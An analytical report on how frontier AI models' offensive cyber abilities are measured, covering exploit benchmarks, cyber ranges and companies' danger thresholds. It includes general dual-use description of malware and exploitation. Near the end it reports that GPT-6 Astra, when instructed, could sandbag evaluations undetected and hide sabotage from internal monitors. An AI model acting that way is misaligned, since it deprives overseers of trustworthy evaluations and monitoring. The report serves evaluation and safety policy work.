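The research organisation RAND ran a more recent trial for AISI, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted security challenges covering network operations, operating systems and vulnerabilities. AI generally had no significant effect on whether people completed a whole attack. On the easiest attack, the estimated gain was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Half of the people with AI met refusals, so a model without safeguards might have helped more. The models used, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are also well behind those of late 2026. Neither study's published list of tasks includes writing malware, so both are at best indirect evidence about it.

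Real cases provide some of the evidence that the trials lack. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, described two kinds to the US Congress in June 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) reports that relatively unsophisticated criminals have profited from developing and selling AI-generated ransomware. This suggests that AI let people with little skill make a product that others would pay for. It doesn't show that the buyers got anything new, since criminals sold ransomware long before they had AI.

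In autumn 2025, an attacker developed the first known malware that calls a general-purpose AI model while running to generate malicious functions on demand. Someone who inspected the program before it ran would find a request to a model in place of the harmful code. Plenty of legitimate software now makes such requests, so this technique makes malware considerably harder to recognise by its code.

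### What is distinct about writing malware

Irregular leaves general coding out of its taxonomy of offensive skills but includes malware writing. In a footnote, the firm accepts that malware writing could be dismissed as not unique enough, because it overlaps significantly with general coding, but says that from experience it found the skill "distinct enough to be worth evaluating separately". The footnote gives no figures, so the strength of this argument depends on which parts of malware writing an ordinary programmer wouldn't already know.

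Irregular's entry has three parts. The first covers individual programs, such as keystroke loggers, backdoors and data-destroying "wipers". As the three pairs showed, much of their code could come from a lawful product, and a good systems programmer would already know most of it. Of the three parts, this one supports the footnote least.

Malware also needs infrastructure through which it can receive commands. Irregular's example is configuring DNS servers, which translate internet names into addresses, to communicate with the malware. Administrators configure such servers every day, but an attacker's work differs once defenders try to find and block the servers. An ordinary service is meant to be easy to find, whereas an attacker's server must be reachable by infected machines and hard for anyone else to find. A test without defenders would miss that difference.

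The same is true of evading detection, which is arguably the part of malware writing most separate from ordinary coding, since most programs don't need to hide from security software. Irregular lists it under operational security rather than malware. This is partly reasonable, because an intruder who uses no malware also has to stay hidden, but it means an evaluator would have to combine the two entries to learn whether a model can write malware that would last on a defended machine. JAWS-Bench does not test this, because its four stages end when the program runs.

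The last part of the entry is malware that itself acts as infrastructure, such as a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that spreads to small-business routers and lets the attacker run commands on them at will. A botnet has to get into each new machine without permission, usually with a stolen or guessed password or by exploiting a vulnerability. A model could write everything else in the program and still fail at this step, so a test of whether the malware can spread is largely a test of exploitation.

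## Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as a test

Evaluators can grade an exploit by running it, whatever its author intended. It might only crash the program, or it might open a protected file or take control of the machine. These outcomes require very different amounts of skill, and Lee and Brumley (2026) argue in *ExploitBench* that tests which record only a pass or a fail hide the difference. They describe exploitation as a ladder on which an attacker gains control of a program step by step. The idea also applies to tasks outside their test, from spotting a flaw in code to taking over a company's network.

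### The older puzzle sets

Early evaluations relied heavily on capture-the-flag puzzles, such as the 40 in Cybench, a widely used set. Irregular reports that the top score on Cybench rose from about 10 per cent in early 2024 to 82 per cent by November 2025, although some of the rise may come from models having seen the puzzles in training. CVE-Bench has 40 tasks based on known flaws in web applications. When it was released, the best agents could exploit at most 13 per cent of them.

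AISI's own puzzles stayed difficult a little longer. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that in spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of the expert-level tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 52.4 per cent. By the autumn, Irregular's private tests of single skills were also becoming too easy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 per cent on vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

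Evaluators call a test saturated when the best models score near its maximum. Such a test can still show that a small model is weak or that a new version has got worse.

### Spotting a flaw

In the most basic task, a model receives source code or access to a running system and has to find a vulnerability. Defenders do this all the time. For example, Geller (2026) reports in *Wiz uses AI to find vulnerabilities in railroads, hospitals* that Wiz, a Google subsidiary, offers free scans to operators of critical infrastructure.

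Grading is hard because a model can list a hundred suspicious lines of code, and if the flaws are new, there is no list of known flaws to check them against. BountyBench avoids this problem by using 40 web application flaws that people have already found and reported for a reward. It scores detection, exploitation and repair separately, so a model that fails to find a flaw can still get credit for fixing it.

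The alternative is to let models search current software and count the flaws they find. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-6 Astra, which found two zero-days during testing, according to Alex Goryachev (2026). Such finds are good evidence that the model can discover new flaws, but they are hard to turn into a score. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that the results depend on the choice of software, the timing, the tools and luck, and that nobody can reuse a flaw as a clean test once it is public. A flaw may also be useless to an attacker, for instance if it is in code that the deployed program never runs.

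### Reproducing a known flaw

CyberGym, released in 2025, is the main test of whether a model can show that a reported flaw is real. It has 1,507 tasks based on past vulnerabilities in 188 large software projects. The model gets the old source code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. A program grades the input by checking whether it causes a crash, so the model doesn't have to use the flaw to take over the computer.

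Maintainers do the same job whenever they receive a vague bug report. A high score on this task is probably weaker evidence of danger than a high score on any other task on the ladder.

Lee and Brumley object that existing benchmarks count a crash as successful exploitation. This is a fair warning about how people read the scores, but a bit harsh on CyberGym. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) classify CyberGym as a test of reproduction and leave it out of their list of exploitation benchmarks. Several of them had worked on CyberGym, and the team built ExploitGym because frontier models were already doing well on tests like CyberGym.

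### Building an exploit

ExploitGym tests the step after CyberGym, which is turning an input that triggers a vulnerability into a working exploit. The model receives that input, the source code and a description of the vulnerability. Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

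Each task has a flag that the model can reach only by running code with privileges it isn't supposed to have. A program checks the flag, and an AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to decide whether the model used the assigned vulnerability or an easier one nearby. Wang and colleagues compared two such judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56.

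The researchers ran the main test with standard defences off and a limit of two hours per task. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54, and no other model on more than 15. They then repeated the solved tasks with standard defences on, such as shuffling the program's memory so an attacker can't predict where anything is. Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21.

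Models also captured flags by exploiting a different vulnerability from the one they had been given, which didn't count. GPT-5.5 captured 90 this way and Mythos Preview 69. Usually they had noticed a more useful flaw nearby, but in a few cases they decided the assigned flaw was unexploitable and looked for another. ExploitGym isn't meant to test discovery, but these runs are some of the better evidence that models can find flaws without being pointed to them.

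By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 42.4 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It is hard to say how far that is from the highest achievable score, because Wang and colleagues do not have a working exploit for every task and some of the vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit.

ExploitBench is smaller and more detailed. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, with the engine's own defences on. The model gets a description of the flaw and the code that fixed it, but no input that triggers the flaw. Each attempt can last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. Lee and Brumley preferred a turn limit to a time limit because some companies' models respond more slowly.

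Their grader checks for 16 separate achievements and uses no AI judge. To test whether a model can read memory it shouldn't, for example, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the model's code returns it, so a model can't pass by claiming success. For each of three models, the table gives the number of vulnerabilities, out of 41, on which the model reached each level in the best of three attempts. The "sandbox" is a barrier inside V8 that keeps a fault from spreading to the rest of the program.

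| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own choosing | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A test that stopped at the crash would have put GPT-5.5 fairly close to Mythos Preview. The large gap only appears at the sandbox.

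Defenders build exploits too, although less often than they reproduce crashes. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), their reasons include finding out how serious a flaw is, testing defences and developing repairs. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 vulnerability of the kind in ExploitBench. Mythos Preview's attempts cost about $204 each, so Lee and Brumley spent roughly $1,400, including failed attempts, for every vulnerability it fully exploited.

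These results are from May 2026. In early September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for the company's previous model.

Percentages on ExploitBench include partial progress, so they are not the share of vulnerabilities for which a model wrote working exploits. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave it a score of 32 per cent, although it achieved code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable models achieved it on 20, on average.

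### Chaining exploits on real systems

An attacker who can run code inside V8 still has to get past Chrome's other barriers to control someone's computer. Attacks on well-protected systems therefore often need several exploits, used one after another. Irregular designed FrontierCyber to test this on real products, including phones, routers, databases and web services, with their normal defences turned on wherever possible.

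The model gets a starting position and an objective, but it isn't told where to look for flaws, and none have been planted in these systems. In one type of task, it can send a text message to a physical phone and must gain access that survives a restart. In another, it controls an app with no special permissions and must copy a file from the phone's downloads folder. The model succeeds if it recovers a hidden value that is only available once it has reached the objective.

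Because there is no intended solution, Irregular can't know beforehand how hard a task is, or even whether anyone can solve it. Its staff estimate the difficulty from things like the strength of the defences and how thoroughly other researchers have examined the software, then revise the estimate after seeing what models do.

Evaluators also look for partial progress. For instance, they might install an app with an unusual name on a phone where the model is confined to the browser. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably obtained information that the browser should have blocked. Automated checks can't interpret all such evidence, so experts review some of it, and these partial scores are less objective than a captured flag.

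In one early result, a model used a new chain of vulnerabilities to access private information on a phone. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but the model had no success against fully hardened ones. Professional security testers do similar work under contract, and phone makers pay researchers for such chains.

FrontierCyber's main drawback is that its difficulty changes over time. Vendors fix flaws, and a vulnerability that was unknown in June may have a public write-up by September. Irregular therefore treats two models' results as comparable only if it tested both on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. This rules out the simplest use of a benchmark, comparing this year's model with last year's.

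### Taking over a network

In AISI's ranges, the model has to move from machine to machine. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four sections of a company network, and AISI deliberately left a route through it. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, and completed the range in one of ten attempts. By then, four publicly released models with private weights had also completed it, the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

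Companies hire penetration testers to do the same thing to their own networks.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run when AISI first used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after losing one run to an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

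Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its three separately managed Windows networks, for the corporate side, administration and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the machines. Most importantly, AISI didn't plant a way in. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

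The models started with a connection to the network but no login. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the research network and prove it by recovering a scrambled copy of its administrator's password. They received no other guidance. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had never seen models do in its ranges. Both models always solve this range, so only time and cost still distinguish them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

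Much of the press coverage focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Some reports compared this with the five months AISI had spent building the range. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, that compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. A useful comparison would need the time human attackers take on the same range.

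The range had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond. It also had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that real networks accumulate. Thesis9 notes that the small size could have made the test harder or easier, since there were fewer ways in but also less to search. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, which may have helped models whose goal was to recover a password.

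A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the external machines. AISI says this effectively gave them a foothold in the network from the start. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a fairly secure network from within, but weaker evidence that they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

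### Where scores are too high

Planted flaws guarantee an attack route in ranges, as they do in CTFs, so a model in The Last Ones never has to consider that the network might be secure. This probably matters less for the strongest models than it used to, since both Astra models solved a range without a planted route. However, the router mistake weakens that conclusion.

Known solutions are a bigger problem for tests built on public vulnerabilities, because a model may solve them partly from memory. Lee and Brumley's 41 vulnerabilities all date from 2024 or later, so people had more than two years to write about the oldest of them before GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI also tested the model on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. According to noze, it scored 39 per cent.

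The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so memorisation may not explain the whole 61-point difference. Some evidence suggests that models can exploit a vulnerability without a published solution. One of GPT-5.4's successes on ExploitGym involved a V8 flaw reported in October 2025, after the model's training data ended. The model started with five lines of code that produced only a harmless error in the normal version of V8 and developed them into a working exploit. The exploit worked only with the standard defences turned off.

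Tests also give models information that an attacker might not have. In ExploitBench, this includes the patch, which shows roughly where the flaw is. This is realistic for attacks on people who haven't installed an update, since anyone can read a published patch. But it makes the score too high as a measure of how well a model could exploit zero-days, which have no patch yet.

The most serious omission in the network tests is probably active defenders. In The Last Ones, models face no penalty for noisy activity, and in Zero Energy nobody responds to alarms. GPT-6 Astra was much better at breaking in than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but on Irregular's separate evasion test it scored 52 per cent to Sol's 51. Active defenders might have stopped some of Astra's successful runs, but no public result shows how many.

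Scores measured with safeguards off also overstate what the public can do with a model. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task. However, they used ordinary prompts, and a determined attacker would try to get around the filters. Kimi K3's scores need little correction, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

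Every test gives the model an explicit goal, which Irregular defends on the grounds that real attackers also have a particular target and aim. That seems right when a criminal is instructing the model, but it is less convincing when a model is acting against its operators' wishes, because it would have to choose the goal itself. A single goal can also leave out much of a real attack. In Zero Energy, the model had completed its task once it had the password, whereas a thief would still have to find the valuable files and get them out.

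### Where scores are too low

A model's score depends on the software through which it acts, often called a harness or scaffold. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy Booz Allen tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, but a cheap harness then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it benefits from alarm about this, but other tests support the basic point.

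In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 achieved code execution on only one vulnerability, and only when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. That setup cost about $10 per attempt, compared with $51 for the standard one. Lee and Brumley also tried sending models reminders during the task, such as a prompt to submit what they had so far. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 vulnerabilities instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Model rankings may therefore change from one harness to another, and attackers can use whichever works best.

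Time limits have a similar effect on strong models. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit from two hours to six, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no further progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours, so a short test understates the difference between them. ExploitGym also allowed only one attempt per task, whereas an attacker can usually try again.

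Some benchmarks grade exploits more strictly than an attacker would. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags in ExploitGym but received credit for only 157 tasks, because it captured the rest without using the intended flaw. The lower figure is right for a defender who wants to know whether one particular flaw is dangerous, but the higher figure is a better guide to attacks, since an attacker can use any route that works. ExploitBench requires an exploit to work in three rounds out of three, which excludes some exploits that an attacker could use.

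Models sometimes do badly because they give up early or refuse the task. Claude Opus 4.7 solved only 7 ExploitGym tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and Wang and colleagues found that it often concluded early that a vulnerability was unexploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even with the filters off, because it still had refusals learned in training. Both kinds of failure are weak evidence of what the model could do with more persistent instructions.

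Finally, the hardest tests use much tougher targets than most criminals choose. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that real attacks are considerably simpler than most CTF challenges because criminals want easy money. Criminals still succeed with flaws that are years old, and Sanabria sees no sign yet of a rise in the use of zero-days. If so, a model can be useful to criminals long before it can exploit a modern browser. Kimi K3, for example, produced no complete exploits for V8 but took over AISI's small, weakly defended network in one of ten attempts.

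## When a cyber capability is called dangerous

AI companies call a cyber capability dangerous when it reaches a threshold they set in advance, at which they commit to further tests or stronger safeguards. A small model that solves beginners' capture-the-flag puzzles has offensive skill, but no developer would restrict it for that reason. Benchmark scores are evidence about whether a model has reached the threshold. The threshold is usually a sentence or two in a company's safety framework, so whether a capability counts as dangerous depends heavily on the wording.

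### Four kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold by what the developer has to measure.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. It is the easiest kind of threshold to measure, and a developer can apply it before testing anything. But more training doesn't always mean more risk. Two models trained with the same amount of computing could differ greatly at exploitation if only one was trained on security work.

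A capability threshold is defined by something the model can do, such as writing an exploit for an unknown flaw. The Forum considers capabilities a better guide to risk than compute and easier to measure than risk itself. For cyber, companies use capability thresholds more than any other kind. However, it is difficult to design tests for the capabilities most closely connected to harm.

A risk threshold sets an unacceptable likelihood or severity of harm. For example, a company might decide not to release a model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one in a thousand. Risk thresholds are closest to what people care about, but nobody can estimate such a probability reliably, because it depends on attackers, defenders and luck as well as on the model.

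An outcome threshold describes a harmful scenario, such as the takeover of a company's network, and the developer assesses how much the model would contribute to it. Such a threshold is clearly connected to real harm, but realistic scenarios are hard to write and test, and a short list will leave some out.

The Forum suggests that developers could combine methods, using compute to decide which models to examine more closely and then comparing those with a reference model. This would save effort, but because the comparison only measures differences, it would miss a dangerous new model if the reference model was just as dangerous.

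These kinds of threshold overlap in practice. The Forum classes Meta's cyber thresholds as outcomes, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts Meta among nine companies with capability thresholds. Both descriptions are fair, since taking over a network is both something a model can do and a harmful outcome. The Forum lists Google DeepMind's threshold as a capability, although the threshold refers to expected harm, which is a measure of risk.

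METR also observes that xAI and Magic, unlike most other developers, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks in their policies. A numerical threshold leaves less room for argument about whether a model has crossed it, but it also ties the company to one test, which models may soon saturate or may have memorised.

### The companies' wording

The table paraphrases the main cyber thresholds of six companies. Anthropic's wording is from September 2026, and OpenAI restated its Critical conditions that month without changing their substance. The other entries come from the Forum's survey of January 2026.

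| Company and level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by running whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets automatically, or by finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real operations without human help |
| OpenAI, Critical | Either finds zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems and writes working exploits with no human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
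| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Gives meaningful technical help with operations that use known techniques, but needs human input to complete large ones |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Runs operations entirely by itself, with "novel offensive capability development and adaptive persistence" |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automatically takes over a company-sized network that follows best security practice, such as full patching and multi-factor login |
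| Meta, Cyber 2 | Automatically finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them |
| Microsoft, Medium | Helps a low-skilled attacker with simple attacks by partly automating tasks such as choosing targets, but not execution |
| Microsoft, High | Gives low-to-medium-skilled attackers "meaningful uplift" in highly disruptive or destructive attacks, for example through new zero-day chains or complex malware |
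| Microsoft, Critical | Gives a low-skilled attacker "meaningful uplift" in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities, or lets a well-funded expert use novel strategies against hardened targets |
| Amazon | Gives "material uplift", beyond public research and tools, that lets a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |

Google DeepMind's entry is the vaguest, since it doesn't mention any particular skill. Meta's entries are the most concrete, but the second depends on how quickly defenders find and fix flaws. If defenders became much faster, a model could drop below that threshold without changing. Microsoft's High and Critical levels are hard to tell apart where they concern low-skilled attackers, because a new zero-day chain would normally involve major vulnerabilities.

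These thresholds rarely mention malware. In January, only Microsoft and Anthropic included it, both as "complex malware", while the Forum found that nearly every company treated the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker. The emphasis on zero-days is probably right for severe harm, since ordinary malware is easy to get without AI. But a model could write malware very well and still cross few of these thresholds.

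### Anthropic's two documents

The Forum took Anthropic's January wording from the May 2025 edition of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for catastrophic risks. The entry soon became out of date, because Anthropic put a complete rewrite of the policy into effect 11 days after the Forum published its survey on 13 February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, has four thresholds, none of which is for cyber capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automating research in key fields. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and a footnote leaves legal definitions of the term to separate compliance frameworks.

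Anthropic had already published such a document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025 to comply with California's new AI law and other regulations. The framework, which the law requires, rates cyber offence risk in tiers. Someone who read only the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary, might wrongly conclude that Anthropic had stopped rating cyber risk. Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition intensified.

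Cyber still affects the voluntary policy indirectly. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Help for novices and attacks without people

Companies word their thresholds differently, but the Forum finds two ideas in most of them. One is that a model could significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. It might supply specialised knowledge, explain why something isn't working or give step-by-step instructions. The danger is that many more people could then attack targets that only experts could before.

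The other is that a model could carry out a whole attack without human intervention. A criminal group can attack only as many targets at once as its skilled members can handle. An autonomous model could run continuously, with copies attacking many organisations at the same time.

Developers need separate evidence that a model helps novices and that it can carry out attacks on its own. Uplift studies measure the first, and cyber ranges test the second. By late 2026, the evidence for autonomous attack was much stronger than the evidence for uplift. RAND's trial for AISI found that models gave little clear benefit to people attempting whole attacks, though it used older models. In contrast, both Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed run.

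However, a model that can finish an attack when given only a goal also removes most of the need for expertise. A novice would still have to choose a target, get around the safeguards and know what to do with the result. The reduced need for expertise may be why OpenAI doesn't mention the attacker's skill in its thresholds.

The Forum notes that frameworks generally have no thresholds for help to highly skilled, well-funded groups, although these groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, since it explicitly covers well-funded experts. The Forum suggests that such groups may benefit less from AI in the short term and may pay more attention to international norms. The point about norms seems optimistic, since the Forum's own examples of catastrophic attacks include NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017 and that the US and British governments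 attributed to the Russian military.

The Forum also leaves open whether a threshold should count harm that accumulates. A model might help ten thousand novices commit small thefts, none of them catastrophic on its own. Most of the wording in the table seems to describe a single large attack, but a broad increase in small attacks could also overwhelm defenders.

### "Significant", "hardened" and "severe"

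Companies describe uplift with words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material". According to the Forum, developers still have to judge how much uplift is acceptable, which makes it hard to compare one company's decision with another's. "Significant" is especially confusing because it also has a statistical meaning. RAND estimated that AI raised novices' success on the easiest attack in its study by 18 percentage points. A gain of that size could matter a great deal in practice even if a small trial couldn't distinguish it from chance.

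Amazon's wording is better in one respect, because it specifies a baseline for comparison, publicly available research and tools. It also gives an example of a moderately skilled attacker, someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations. But the baseline changes over time. If "tools" includes AI models that anyone can download, each strong one a competitor releases reduces the uplift a new model provides. Every developer could then stay below the threshold while attackers' abilities kept growing.

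"Hardened" is just as vague. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, while Irregular found that the same model had no success against fully hardened targets. Zero Energy had security software but nobody to respond to alarms. These results are compatible only if "hardened" covers a wide range of defences. The Forum says there is limited consensus on best practice in security. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and its Critical level to "hardened" ones, so the distinction between its two highest ratings depends partly on the word "reasonably".

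Some companies put figures on the severity of harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind's threshold, as the Forum reports it, has no figure for "severe scale". Even with a figure, a developer would have to forecast damage from a test result, and the Forum lists how to do this as an open question.

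METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025 version) gives a more exact threshold. It shows what a company's framework might contain if the company followed the EU's code of practice. The sample cyber tier covers a model that can carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than it would cost to employ human experts. The test is whether the model can solve, half of the time, offensive challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to protect it against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of customers who wanted its advanced offensive functions.

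METR offers this threshold only as an example, not as a recommendation. Models had probably passed it by the summer of 2026. The best publicly released model completed The Last Ones, a cyber range that takes a human 20 hours, in seven of ten attempts. One range is a small sample, but it is at least possible to test whether a model has passed the threshold. However, the threshold measures the length of a task, which is only loosely connected to danger. An eight-hour attack on an undefended practice network could matter much less than a two-hour attack on a hospital.

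### How GPT-6 Astra became Critical

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company applies such wording. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. On 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert opinion.

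"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than "has reached", but OpenAI acted on it immediately. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored its reasoning and actions for signs of danger. Staff no longer had to show that Astra was dangerous before the company tightened its controls.

On 1 September, OpenAI said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. On OpenAI's rebuilt version of ExploitBench, which used 20 serious V8 flaws, Astra wrote working exploits much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two zero-days during the test and used them in a chain of exploits.

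Experts also led tests on well-protected products. Astra broke out of a browser through previously unknown flaws, and it combined several operating system vulnerabilities to go from an ordinary user account to full administrative control. OpenAI based its rating on all these results together, which is consistent with the Forum's advice to rely on several evaluations because a single one is unlikely to be conclusive.

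A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions, and OpenAI never said which one Astra had met. OpenAI summarized Astra as able to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This description closely matches the condition about zero-days, and nearly all the published evidence also concerns that condition.

The published examples don't exactly match the condition, though, which requires zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems with no human intervention. The examples come from a JavaScript engine, a browser and an operating system. Even if no person guided every step, someone could still have guided some of them, and OpenAI doesn't describe how much the experts contributed during the tests they led. The company may have stronger evidence that it hasn't published, since details of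 unfixed flaws would help attackers.

The condition about whole attacks has less support. To meet it, a model given a goal such as stealing a company's research would have to devise a novel strategy and carry it out against a hardened target. OpenAI's September announcement describes no test of this kind. AISI's Zero Energy results came closer, but they appeared three months later and were obtained on a network that nobody was defending.

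OpenAI's decision was a sensible precaution, even though the public evidence does not quite meet the literal wording. Finding zero-days and chaining them in two well-protected products is a serious capability. Waiting until Astra had done the same in "many" systems would have delayed the safeguards without making anyone safer.

### What the rating changed

OpenAI released Astra despite the top rating. The release came on 3 September, two days after OpenAI announced the rating and less than four weeks after its first warning. Under its framework, OpenAI first had to conclude that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It considered that such harm could happen if criminals used Astra or if Astra took harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

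OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how the company responded to both. OpenAI isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies and required alignment tests before internal use. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it had flagged as potentially high-risk. It also added monitoring wherever outside users let the model operate tools, which took significant computing power. At first, only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber functions.

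Some delays had a cause other than the rating. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its infrastructure. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. Astra was not involved in the incident, and these pauses would presumably have happened whatever its cyber rating.

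OpenAI found that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes hid sabotage from OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra generally broke fewer restrictions than its predecessor. Still, the findings cast some doubt on low evaluation scores and on monitoring, which was one of the main safeguards that justified the release.

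### A lower rating on the same day

Also on 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, placed that model in the lower of the company's two cyber tiers. The card describes Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's strongest cyber model so far. Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs. In a test on Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's outer defences, it was given a set of known crashes and produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. In an internal test of unguided discovery and exploitation, it redirected the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with 13 for its predecessor.

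Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to Tier 2, but that the company had "yet to see novel offensive capability". Since Tier 1 refers to known attack techniques, "novel" in Tier 2 probably means inventing a new kind of attack. It can't just mean finding a new flaw, because an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had discovered the crashes used in the Firefox test in a version of Firefox that Mozilla later repaired. A model can meet OpenAI's zero-day condition, however, by exploiting new flaws with familiar methods.

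The different definitions therefore explain part of the gap between the two ratings. A difference in capability may also contribute, because Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and Mythos 5.1 did not. But Anthropic tested with the benchmark's standard harness and warned that its results might not be directly comparable with other published scores.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the document. Anthropic again saw no indication that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Under this definition, a model can keep improving at exploitation for a long time without leaving Tier 1.

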